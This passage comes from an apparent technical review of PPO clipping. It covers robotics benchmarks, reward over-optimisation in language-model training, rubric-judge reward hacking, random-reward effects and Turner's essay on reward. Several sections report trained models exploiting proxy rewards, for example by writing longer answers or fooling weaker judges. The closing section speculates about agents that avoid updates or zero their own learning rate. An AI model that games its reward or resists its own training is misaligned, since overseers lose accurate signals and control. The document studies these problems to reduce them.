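| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
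| PPO with details but no clip | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Most of PPO's apparent advantage over TRPO came from implementation details. In the usual comparison, PPO has these details and TRPO does not, and PPO leads by 501, 470 and 220 on the three tasks. PPO's lead is −56, 99 and 88 when neither has them, and 242, 47 and −224 when both do.

Removing the clip lowered the return by 13% on Walker2d and 6% on Hopper, and made no clear difference on Humanoid. The study concludes that PPO doesn't need clipping to perform well. But its search for good settings led to learning rates for the unclipped version that were 5 to 7.5 times lower than PPO's. The smaller steps probably had much of the effect that clipping has in the standard version.

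Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, reached the opposite conclusion. When they widened the clipping interval from ε = 0.2 to 0.6, or removed the clip, training failed on all their MuJoCo tasks. The two results are compatible if clipping is one of several ways to limit an update. Removing the clip would then ruin training at a learning rate chosen for PPO but do little harm at a much lower one.

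A clip that is too tight can also stall learning. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025) trained an agent to find objects in simulated buildings. The agent succeeded 78.3% of the time with ε = 0.2, but learning stagnated with ε = 0.001. Even a moderate clip may slightly lower the return where updates are already safe. Su and colleagues found that clipping lowered the final return by roughly half a percent in a small controlled test, though they do not extend this result to PPO with neural networks.

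### A comparison of 250,000 policies

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, tested more than 50 design choices by training over 250,000 policies on five MuJoCo tasks. They varied related choices together, because the best value of one often depends on another. For each option, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores of policies trained with it, which estimates how well the option does after a modest search over the other settings.

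PPO's clipped objective did best on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the fifth. The plain policy gradient and V-trace did worse on all five. V-trace corrects for old data with a capped probability ratio but never removes a sample's gradient. The experiment also varied the learning rate, so a badly chosen learning rate is a less likely explanation for these differences than in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Clipping may help mainly by making good settings easier to find.

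The study confirmed that small details affect performance. Initialising the policy's last layer with much smaller weights raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. Normalising the observations was crucial on every task except Hopper, and the learning rate and discount factor also had large effects.

The experiments by Andrychowicz and colleagues did not support every detail of OpenAI's program. Clipping the change in the critic's estimates made performance worse at every threshold tested. Recomputing the advantages before each pass over a batch worked better than computing them once, as standard PPO does, so stale advantages seem to cause some harm. Adding a KL penalty or an entropy bonus helped only on HalfCheetah, a running two-legged robot. The researchers suggest that PPO's clipped objective already limits the updates and that a well-chosen starting policy already explores enough.

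### How accurate the gradient is

A typical PPO batch in these tasks contains about 2,000 actions. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) compared gradient estimates from batches of this size with a much more accurate estimate from up to ten million actions. It measured their agreement by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees.

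The ordinary estimates were poor, and the similarity was sometimes zero or negative. It was lower on Humanoid than on easier tasks and fell during training. The policies still kept improving. A run of a million steps has nearly 500 batches, so updates that point only slightly in the right direction on average can add up to a large improvement.

The critic's predictions on Walker2d were also inaccurate, differing from the true values by about 50% even though they fitted their training targets well. This can happen because the targets depend partly on the critic's own earlier predictions. The critic was still very useful, as policies trained without any baseline received little more than a tenth of the reward of those trained with it.

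Ilyas and colleagues also checked whether moving in the direction of an update raised the return as well as the surrogate. Early in training it raised both, but later it often raised the surrogate while lowering the return, as in the two-state example. With far more data, this mismatch largely disappeared for TRPO but not for PPO. Extra data removes noise, so PPO's remaining mismatch must have another cause, perhaps the size of its steps. The paper describes the mismatch as happening "often", and "consistently" for PPO with large samples, but gives no frequency.

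*Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) argues that better value estimates from the critic greatly improve the plain policy gradient. It finds no strong link between keeping a policy inside a trust region and improving the policy.

### How far the ratios leave the clipping interval

Wang and colleagues measured the probability ratios after each PPO update, with ε = 0.2 and ten runs per MuJoCo task. On Hopper, Walker2d and Reacher (a robot arm task), more than 30% of the ratios were outside the clipping interval of 0.8 to 1.2. The largest ratio exceeded 4 on every task. For 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task, the gradient of the whole batch pushed a clipped ratio further outside the interval.

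The policy as a whole may still change only slightly. On Humanoid, *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* found that PPO's largest ratios consistently exceeded the clipping limit while its average KL divergence stayed small. Clipping also seems to prevent the most extreme changes. *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (2026) found that TRPO often had the largest ratios of the methods it compared, sometimes by orders of magnitude, and that PPO substantially reduced these extremes.

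*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* replaces the zero gradient of a clipped sample with one that pulls the policy back when the KL divergence is too large. Final returns were about 15% higher than PPO's on Walker2d and 24% higher on Hopper, but slightly lower on Swimmer. The paper also found that PPO with the clipped term alone performed extremely badly, which supports keeping the gradient of samples whose probability has moved the wrong way.

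### Newer clipping rules

Such samples are common. In *Directional-Clamp PPO*, Karpel, Sabach and colleagues (2025) measured how often PPO training made an action with a positive advantage less likely, or one with a negative advantage more likely. Averaged over seven MuJoCo tasks, this happened to 43% of samples with positive advantages and 37% of those with negative ones. An update that ignored the advantages would move about half the samples the wrong way, so PPO does only somewhat better than chance on individual samples. This fits the poor gradient estimates that Ilyas and colleagues found.

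Directional-Clamp PPO triples the gradient of a sample once its ratio has moved more than ε in the wrong direction. The share of such samples fell by about a third, from 6–7% to about 4%. Over five runs per task, final returns rose by 38% on Hopper and by 26% on both Swimmer and Humanoid. They changed by less than 3% on the other four tasks.

The reason for these gains is less clear. The total share of samples that moved the wrong way barely changed, and a stricter version that acted on smaller deviations gave lower returns. Karpel and colleagues suggest that some of these movements may help exploration. Standard PPO also had a low score in the Hopper comparison, earning 938 against 2,513 on an earlier version of the task in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, so better settings might have closed some of the gap.

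Other new rules have had mixed results. *Dual-Adaptive Z-Score PPO* (2026) varies the width of the clipping interval during training. It did best on Acrobot, where a two-part pendulum must swing upwards, but standard PPO had the highest final return on the pole-balancing task CartPole. Lascu and colleagues found that Fisher–Rao PPO did noticeably worse than PPO on Walker2d until they made its penalty about ten times stronger. They believe their method is more sensitive to the penalty's strength than PPO is to ε.

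*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) questions whether clipping and KL penalties are different methods. It proves that a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample can reproduce the gradient of the clipped objective exactly. On five MuJoCo tasks, the two versions produced matching learning curves. But the coefficient is zero for every sample that still contributes to the update, and for the rest it is set to cancel the gradient. When the advantage is positive, the cancelling coefficient is negative, so the term isn't a penalty in the usual sense. The matching curves therefore confirm the algebra, but they don't show that an ordinary KL penalty works as well as clipping. Penalties with one coefficient for all samples fell behind on Humanoid and on Ant, a four-legged robot.

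### When the network stops telling states apart

Long training can make clipping much less effective. In *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), Moalla, Miele and colleagues trained PPO on six Atari games and four MuJoCo tasks, with five runs per setting. They tracked the policy network's *features*, the outputs of its last hidden layer, from which it computes the action probabilities. A well-functioning network produces different features for states that require different actions. They measured this variety by the features' *rank*, here the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of the variation.

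The rank fell during training in five of the six games and in seven of the eight MuJoCo settings (four tasks, each with two types of network). In three games and three MuJoCo tasks, the return eventually collapsed. More passes over each batch made the collapse happen earlier, but it also happened with fewer passes when training ran long enough.

In a collapsed network, nearly all the units in the last hidden layer are *dead*, meaning their output no longer varies with the state. The policy then gives all actions nearly equal probability in every state. Its entropy is therefore high, which would normally suggest healthy exploration.

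Updates for one state can always push the ratios in similar states past the clipping limit, but this gets much worse when the rank of the features falls. The features of different states become multiples of one another, so an update for one state changes the policy in all of them.

Suppose the robot with the can has only one working feature, with a value of 1 in the first room and 3 in the second. It starts out walking half the time in each room, and walking has a positive advantage in both. Each update raises the log-odds of walking three times as much in the second room as in the first. The probability of walking therefore reaches the clipping limit of 0.6 sooner in the second room, and samples from that room stop contributing. Samples from the first room keep raising the probability in both rooms until it reaches 0.6 in the first. By then, the robot walks with probability 0.77 in the second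 room, a ratio of 1.54.

The damage then compounds, because large uncontrolled changes degrade the features further. The network also loses its ability to learn new targets, so later updates don't repair the damage. Moalla and colleagues found extreme ratios around the collapse, but no significant link between ratios and features while the features were still rich. Their mechanism therefore explains the final failure better than it explains ordinary violations of the clipping interval.

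Their remedy, *proximal feature optimisation*, adds a penalty to PPO's loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[\sum_t \big|\phi_\theta(s_t) - \phi_{\text{old}}(s_t)\big|^2\Big]$$

Here φ is the input to the last hidden layer's activation function. The penalty uses this input rather than the output because a dead unit's output passes back little or no gradient. With the penalty, the networks had fewer dead units, higher rank and less extreme ratios. The return no longer collapsed in Phoenix and NameThisGame, the two Atari games where the study examined collapse most closely. The penalty also slows changes in the policy, so the experiment can't fully separate the benefit of better features from that of smaller updates.

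Sharing layers between the policy and the critic helped in those two games but was harmful in Gravitar, where rewards are rare. To test whether rare rewards were responsible, the researchers hid 90% of the rewards in Phoenix, and sharing became harmful there too. Resetting the Adam optimiser's memory after each batch reduced the problem but did not prevent collapse. The networks were all fairly small and had no normalisation layers, so the results may not carry over to large language models.

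### A shaped reward that stopped a controller from finishing

A student project for a 2026 Stanford course varied the reward while keeping the algorithm fixed. The students used PPO to train a controller with about 7,000 parameters to repair faulty Python programs. At each step the controller chose one of eight actions, such as asking a fixed language model for an edit, running the tests or stopping, but it wrote no code itself. One reward gave 1 for stopping with all the visible tests passing. Another added eight small bonuses and penalties to encourage careful checking, such as 0.05 for each valid new test.

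With the simple reward, the controllers solved about 74% of 29 held-out problems. With the shaped reward, all five runs ended up solving none, although four had solved 80–90% of a smaller set early in training. By the end, these controllers ran tests on 31% of steps and chose to stop on 4%. Their episodes averaged 14.5 steps out of a maximum of 20.

The bonuses were not potential-based, so they could change which policy was best. But the controllers did not maximise the shaped reward either. They could have collected the same bonuses and also earned the final reward of 1 by stopping before time ran out, while the tests were passing.

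The result of exactly zero may exaggerate how much the controllers had changed. The students evaluated them without random sampling, which probably means always taking the most likely action. A controller that gave another action a slightly higher probability than stopping would then never stop. Each run also lasted only about 4,000 steps, and the project tested only one set of bonuses.

### Average return and the best possible return

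Experiments like these can show which of two versions gets a higher return on average on the chosen tasks, with the chosen settings. The result also depends on how the researchers measure returns. Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged them over all of training, which favours methods that learn quickly, while the tests of Directional-Clamp PPO compared returns at the end.

Controlled experiments usually can't show how far a policy is from the best possible return, because that return is unknown for tasks like Humanoid. CartPole is an exception because its score has a fixed maximum, which PPO soon gets close to. On the harder tasks, policies were still improving, but Ilyas and colleagues judged them "nowhere near the maximum reward possible".

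A higher return in another experiment can show that a policy did not maximise reward. On Swimmer, PPO achieved an average return of 100 in tests by Wang and colleagues. On a later version of the task, Karpel and colleagues got 257 from standard PPO with a discount factor of 0.9999 and other tuned settings, and 324 with their own method. If the two versions are comparable, the earlier policies achieved less than a third of the possible return. The maximum may be higher than 324, which is only the highest score in that comparison.

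## What language-model training shows

When a simulated robot is rewarded for running forward, the reward measures what the designer wants. A language model's reward usually stands in for something harder to measure, such as how much people would like an answer. Experiments on language models therefore have to track both the reward and the quality it stands for. These experiments also use several methods related to PPO, and a result for one may not hold for another.

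### Proxy and gold rewards

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because asking people to judge responses throughout training would be too expensive for a careful study. The gold model chose the better response in each pair, and these choices were used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. PPO then trained a GPT-3 model to produce responses that scored higher on a proxy. The gold model scored the same responses, but those scores were not used in training.

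The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell, which Gao and colleagues call *over-optimisation*. For PPO, the gold score follows this formula closely, except near the start:

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here π_init is the model before reinforcement learning, and α and β are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It returns to its starting value at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller β and almost the same α, so their gold scores peaked later and higher.

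Random errors in the proxy can't by themselves explain the fall. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, as in the example from Kwa and colleagues, the gold score lags behind the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained only on cases where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length when longer answers are no longer better.

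PPO successfully raised the proxy score it was trained on in these runs. Most runs had no KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. Adding one had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on the settings. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting model, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same size.

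### More data and fresh reward models

More preference data makes the proxy harder to over-optimise, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They prove that in a simplified model, the gain in gold score is at most

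$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of gold scores among responses, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because a policy can only pick out good responses among those the comparisons cover, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If every response is relevant (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%. Once K exceeds the logarithm, drifting further from the starting model cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimisation.

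The peak gold scores followed the predicted curve closely, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99 when the preference labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, though, a plain logarithm fitted about as well as its square root. Aouad and colleagues picked the best of many existing samples, or reweighted the samples towards the KL-penalised optimum, rather than training policies with PPO. Their results therefore describe what an almost ideal optimiser can get out of a proxy.

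Developers can also collect new preferences as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues predicted from their formula that splitting the same total drift into k rounds would add βd·log k to the gold score. The second round would add 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of PPO on a 410-million-parameter model. Gold scores improved, but most versions gained little after the third round, which roughly fits the prediction. Some over-optimisation remained in every version after the fourth round.

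Training each reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was more robust, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. An older remedy is to combine the scores of several reward models, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested. Wolf and colleagues describe the gains from plain averaging as limited.

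### When a checklist is the reward

For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, many developers now use a second language model, the judge, to check each response against a list of criteria. The reward is the share of criteria the judge marks as met, weighted by importance. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way with GRPO, using a weaker judge for the reward. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one graded the model's answers to a separate set of hard medical questions.

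The training judge's score and the stronger judge's score both rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the training judge's score had reached 72% and the stronger judge's had fallen to about 28%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. If the training judge were simply too generous by a constant amount, its score would not have risen while the stronger judge's fell. However, the stronger judge's own errors may have changed as the answers did.

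On questions like those used in training, the medical model averaged 98% of the available reward over the last 200 steps, but its answers to the separate medical questions got worse.

A stronger judge can greatly reduce reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO against a weak judge and a strong one. At each checkpoint, they measured how many of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models. On medical questions, the rejection rate rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, most often marking a two-part criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one part.

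Even the strong judge could check answers only against the listed criteria. Judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model to the original, but judges asked for an overall verdict without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to lists that mostly reward answers for including things, so adding another claim is often the easiest way to raise the score.

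Accuracy can begin to fall very early in training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of GRPO on legal questions, the reward rose from −0.35 at step 15 to −0.09 at step 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The measured KL divergence was below 0.01 at that point. If this is an average per token, as in many training logs, the divergence over a whole answer was much larger. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set was 43 percentage points lower than before training, and the answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

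The gap between reward and accuracy is clearest when the reward is crude. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used GRPO and two related methods to train models that read images. When the reward for chart questions depended only on the answer's format, it rose to 4.7 times its starting level, while accuracy rose to 1.1 times its starting level.

### Attempts to slow the decline

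Yang and colleagues' remedy is to remove a random part of the checklist at every training step, so that no trick earns a reward every time. All responses to the same prompt are scored against the same shortened list, which keeps them comparable within a GRPO group. Removing about half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from the stronger judge over the last 200 steps by 2 points on medicine and 7 points on science, but hardly changed the peak scores. The science score still fell by 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the remedy.

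Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change the policy's objective instead. They subtract a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\tilde R(x,y)\big] - \gamma\,|\nabla J(\theta)|^2$$

Here R̃ is the proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty (it is not a discount factor). The idea is that exploits tend to be sharp peaks in the proxy reward. If one way of formatting a wrong answer fools a judge, a slightly different format may lose all the reward. A good answer usually keeps its reward after small changes, so the gradient there stays small.

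Their method took one step per batch and left out GRPO's normalisation, which makes it REINFORCE with the group's average reward as the baseline. In one run, they trained a small model on school mathematics, with a slightly larger model as the judge. The gradient grew sharply when the small model began to fool the judge, and the penalty prevented this. The penalty also outperformed a KL penalty across their other tests. Resetting the reference policy, which Huang and colleagues proposed to protect coverage, also led to flatter regions and a more accurate reward. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which language models don't have, and it gives no guarantee against a wrong answer in a flat region.

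Language models often exploit a reward model by writing longer answers, and the update rule affects how far they do so. Çağatan and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on a reward model with RLOO, a critic-free relative of PPO that compares each response with the average of the others. They report that its win rate in a standard comparison rose from 3.5% to 18.2%, but only from 5.2% to 7.3% after a correction for length, so most of the gain came from longer answers. When they replaced the clip with their smooth penalty, the raw win rate was similar, at 17.1%, but the corrected rate was higher, at 11.3%. The model also kept more of its ability to follow precise instructions. Its score fell from 59.6% to 55.6% with the new rule, compared with 47.0% with RLOO.

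### Why clipping holds back rare tokens

Training also makes a model's responses more alike. *DAPO* (2025), which introduces a modified form of GRPO, reports that the policy's entropy fell quickly in early runs with PPO or GRPO, until some groups of responses to the same question were nearly identical. GRPO learns little from such groups.

They traced part of the problem to the upper edge of the clipping interval. Suppose two tokens have positive advantages and old probabilities of 1% and 90%. With ε = 0.2, the rare token's samples stop contributing to the update once its probability reaches 1.2%. The common token's limit is 108%, so the clip never stops it from rising, and the same is true of any token that starts above 83%. If the rare token rose exactly to its limit on every batch, it would need 25 batches to reach 90%.

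A rare token can still overshoot its limit, but the tokens that reached the upper limit in the DAPO runs had low probabilities, averaging below 20%. The same asymmetry made PPO favour an already common action in the bandit tasks.

DAPO raises the upper edge of the clipping interval from 1.2 to 1.28, so the rare token can rise from 1% to 1.28% in one batch and would need 19 batches to reach 90%. It leaves the lower edge at 0.8 because lowering it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero. With the new interval, entropy stayed higher and the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 36% to 38%.

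Those two points are a small part of DAPO's total gain, and amount to less than one extra problem solved per attempt at the 30-problem competition. DAPO's developers added their changes to GRPO one after another, and the score rose from 30% to 50%. The largest single step, from 42% to 50%, came from replacing questions that the model always or never answered correctly. The order of the changes may also have affected how much each appeared to contribute.

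Jia and colleagues argue that a wider interval for every response misses the point. A correct answer to a hard question gets a larger advantage than one to an easy question, so its ratio should be allowed to rise further. Yet they found that a fixed interval clipped the two at similar rates. In their method, the upper edge depends on how many of the k responses in a group are correct, c:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{high}}(c) = \varepsilon_{\text{low}} + (\varepsilon_{\text{max}} - \varepsilon_{\text{low}})\,\frac{k-c}{k-1}$$

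With eight responses and clipping values between 0.2 and 0.28, the update can raise the ratios of a correct response's tokens to 1.28 if no other response is correct, and to about 1.25 if four of the eight are correct.

Jia and colleagues ran their main tests with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips a single averaged ratio for each response and needs much narrower intervals. They measured variety by *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. With fixed intervals, a small mathematics model's pass@256 on AIME 2024 collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The adaptive interval largely avoided this. They also took a model from step 600 of a fixed-interval run and continued training it with the adaptive interval. It kept a higher pass@k than the original run, which is good evidence that clipping caused some of the decline.

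But clipping can't be the whole cause, because coverage collapse, in which training makes the best responses rare, can happen with exact gradients and no clipping.

### Rewards that carry no information

In 2025, Shao and others reported that some models improved at mathematics even when the reward was random or favoured wrong answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

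Maximising reward cannot explain the gains from random rewards, because every policy has the same expected reward when a coin toss decides it.

Shao and others proposed that the clip was responsible. If updates for other tokens push a token's probability from 90% down to 70%, its ratio is 0.78. A random negative advantage then contributes nothing, because the ratio is below 0.8, but a random positive one still pushes the probability back up. The opposite case, where only a negative advantage has an effect, needs a ratio above 1.2, which a 90% token can't reach. Random rewards therefore tend to protect the most common tokens. Both cases can occur for a 1% token, so it gets no such one-sided protection.

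On this account, training on noise strengthens whatever the model already does most. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons through problems in the style of computer code, which works well for it, while the most common approaches of other model families were less useful. The explanation applies only when training takes several gradient steps per batch, because the clip has no effect on the first step.

Other researchers soon challenged it. One objection is that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark free of this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025. Training with random rewards may have made the model more likely to recall memorised answers, and clipping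 could still be the mechanism.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, prove a limit on how much the upper clip can change GRPO's objective under random rewards, and conclude that the effect is too small to teach the model anything useful. In their experiments, clipping made the policy more certain of its answers, but greater certainty alone did not improve accuracy. They also found that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, and contamination of the Qwen mathematics models cannot explain these gains. Their proof assumes that no token's probability is below some minimum, and the limit becomes very loose when that minimum is tiny, as it is in a real language model. They also cite work by Oertell and others in which random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm.

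These studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings, so the disagreement remains open. However it is resolved, a higher benchmark score after training is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward, unless the benchmark is newer than the model and training with random rewards doesn't produce the same gain.

Whether a model learns to exploit a flawed reward also depends on the responses it already produces, because training cannot reinforce an exploit that the model never tries. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting a flawed reward even after researchers had primed it to do so, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

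### New problems, or the same ones more often

If training mostly strengthens existing behaviour, it may not help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this by comparing base models with versions trained by GRPO and related methods, including PPO. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. With many attempts, the base models caught up and often overtook them, producing correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts.

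A small example shows how both can be true:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training on right-or-wrong rewards is meant to increase pass@1, and here it has. But the policy is stuck well below the highest possible reward because it no longer produces any correct answers to problem B.

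GRPO is likely to favour problems the model can already solve, because the model learns nothing from a question when every response in the group is wrong. If the chance of a correct answer is one in a thousand, a group of 16 responses contains one only 1.6% of the time. Progress on hard problems then has to come from luck or from what the model learns on easier ones, since it uses the same parameters for both.

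Later results are mixed on whether training lets a model solve more problems, sometimes within the same paper. Jia and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. GSPO with a fixed interval raised its pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 60.0% to 73.3%, or from 18 problems to 22, and the adaptive interval raised it to 76.7%. Training therefore made more problems solvable within 16 tries. But base models in the earlier study caught up only at far more than 16 tries, and when Jia and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, pass@256 fell late in training.

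The measure has weaknesses when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Some of the base models' success may be luck of this kind, so it is important to check the reasoning as well as the answer. Failure at k = 1,024 also doesn't prove that the base model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in a million tries will almost certainly fail the test, yet training could in principle raise its success rate to 90%.

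A softmax policy gives every answer a nonzero probability, but training doesn't find answers that are too rare. The results so far suggest that the threshold depends on the clipping rule, the choice of problems and the length of the run, as well as on the base model.

### Agents that act over many turns

A model that plays a game or uses a website takes many turns before the outcome is known, which gives training more chances to go wrong. *RAGEN* (2025) trained small language models with PPO and GRPO on tasks such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Runs often improved for a while and then collapsed in a pattern the paper named the "Echo Trap". The agent began to repeat a few phrases of reasoning that had earned reward earlier. Its attempts at the same task became alike, and the differences in reward between them shrank. The gradient then spiked, and performance usually did not recover.

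Entropy fell during the collapse in RAGEN, but in the collapse that Moalla and colleagues found in Atari games, the policy ended up choosing actions almost at random. Monitoring only for low entropy would therefore miss the Atari collapse.

GRPO's scaling of rewards may make the problem worse. Suppose seven of eight attempts receive a reward of 0.50 and the last receives 0.51. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the last attempt an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had received 1 and the others 0. The closer the rewards are, the more GRPO amplifies the differences between them, which may be just noise.

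The RAGEN developers found that training lasted longer when they kept only the starting situations with the most varied rewards, used a critic, and raised the upper clipping limit as DAPO does. These changes delayed collapse more reliably than they prevented it. A year later, the follow-up *RAGEN-2* (2026) still focused on reasoning collapse in agents trained by reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues saw something similar in single-turn training, where their medical model's answers settled into low-entropy templates late in training. Randomly dropping criteria from the checklist preserved more variety, perhaps because no single template could satisfy every version of it.

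## The argument that reward shapes a policy without becoming its aim

A robot that aims to put cans in the bin and a robot that aims to get its reward button pressed can look identical in training. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that we should not generally expect PPO to produce the second kind. The essay started a long dispute on AI alignment forums, and Turner has since changed parts of the argument.

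### The argument in steps

Turner starts from the policy gradient, in which reward affects each update only through the advantage, a number that sets the update's size and sign. The policy network need not receive the reward as an input.

When a robot puts a can in the bin, some computation produces that behaviour, such as recognising rubbish in the middle of its camera image and reaching for it. Reward makes the behaviour more likely in similar situations. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

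If the robot's computations while tidying are about cans and bins, then training strengthens those computations. Suppose the robot later works out that pressing the button triggers an update. Turner sees no reason why it would press the button itself, because training has strengthened its tendency to tidy, and a press would only strengthen its tendency to press. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something any agent would want.

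Turner allows that some agents could come to value reward. If someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the resulting reward strengthens that thought as well as the eating. An agent that already acts on thoughts about reward can therefore become a reward optimiser. Turner defines this as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. The definition concerns choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

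In the essay, Turner also advises designers to ask what each reward would reinforce, instead of looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise. He regards a reward of 1 for a binned can as part of a training schedule, whereas many practitioners read it as a statement of how good a binned can is.

### Drugs, blueberries and exploration

Convergence theorems seem to contradict this, because if training is certain to reach the optimal policy, and pressing the button earns the most reward, then the trained agent must press it. Turner replies that by the same reasoning, a learning algorithm could force a person to become a drug addict.

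The example uses value iteration, a classical algorithm that keeps a table of every state's value and repeatedly updates each value from those of neighbouring states. Suppose staying at home brings a reward of 1 per step, taking cocaine brings 100, and the cocaine is ten steps away. With γ = 0.9, staying at home is worth 10. Once the value of the drug has spread back through the table, setting out is worth 100 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35. Value iteration therefore sends the agent to take a drug it has never tried. People need not do this, because someone who never takes cocaine never has the habit reinforced. PPO also learns only from the episodes its own policy produces.

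The example shows that the theorems depend on exploration. It doesn't show that an agent would resist the button after trying it, and Turner accepts that an early accidental press would be reinforced. He advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can foresee what pressing it would do. He expects such an agent to leave the button alone, because becoming a button-presser would leave the cans on the floor.

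In the comments, Turner gave a version with fruit. An agent has received a reward of 1 for each raspberry during training, and a maze now contains a blueberry worth 100. The agent foresees that eating the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker, so it stays out of the maze. Since it never eats a blueberry, no update pushes it towards seeking blueberries.

A commenter objected that an agent that can predict its own updates could also predict the reward, and that existing planning programs would go for the blueberry. Another commenter replied that a planner follows the values it has learned, which can differ from the reward.

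The agent would also have to avoid the blueberry extremely reliably. Let p be the probability of choosing the blueberry. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, each update raises the log-odds of that choice by 99p(1 − p). If the agent initially chooses the blueberry once in a thousand episodes, it becomes the usual choice within 13 updates. If the agent initially chooses it once in a million, this takes about 10,000 updates. An entropy bonus would make the agent choose the blueberry more often.

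### Does any convergence theorem apply?

In another exchange, Turner asked for an example of a convergence theorem applying to PPO on an interesting task. The other participant, who was not familiar with PPO, argued that nobody would use reinforcement learning if the theorems didn't hold to a reasonable degree, because people place reward somewhere to get an agent that goes there. They asked whether it is misleading to say that an agent that does go there maximises reward.

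Turner replied that it can be. We observe that the network reliably reaches the place and that this behaviour scores highly. Neither observation implies that the agent cares about reward or would try to obtain it elsewhere.

Turner also gave two reasons why the theorems do not apply in practice. First, they require the agent to visit every state infinitely often, but a real agent that tried everything would soon die, and a language model will not try every possible sequence of tokens even once. Second, they require a particular schedule of learning rates, but an advanced agent might set its own learning rate to zero.

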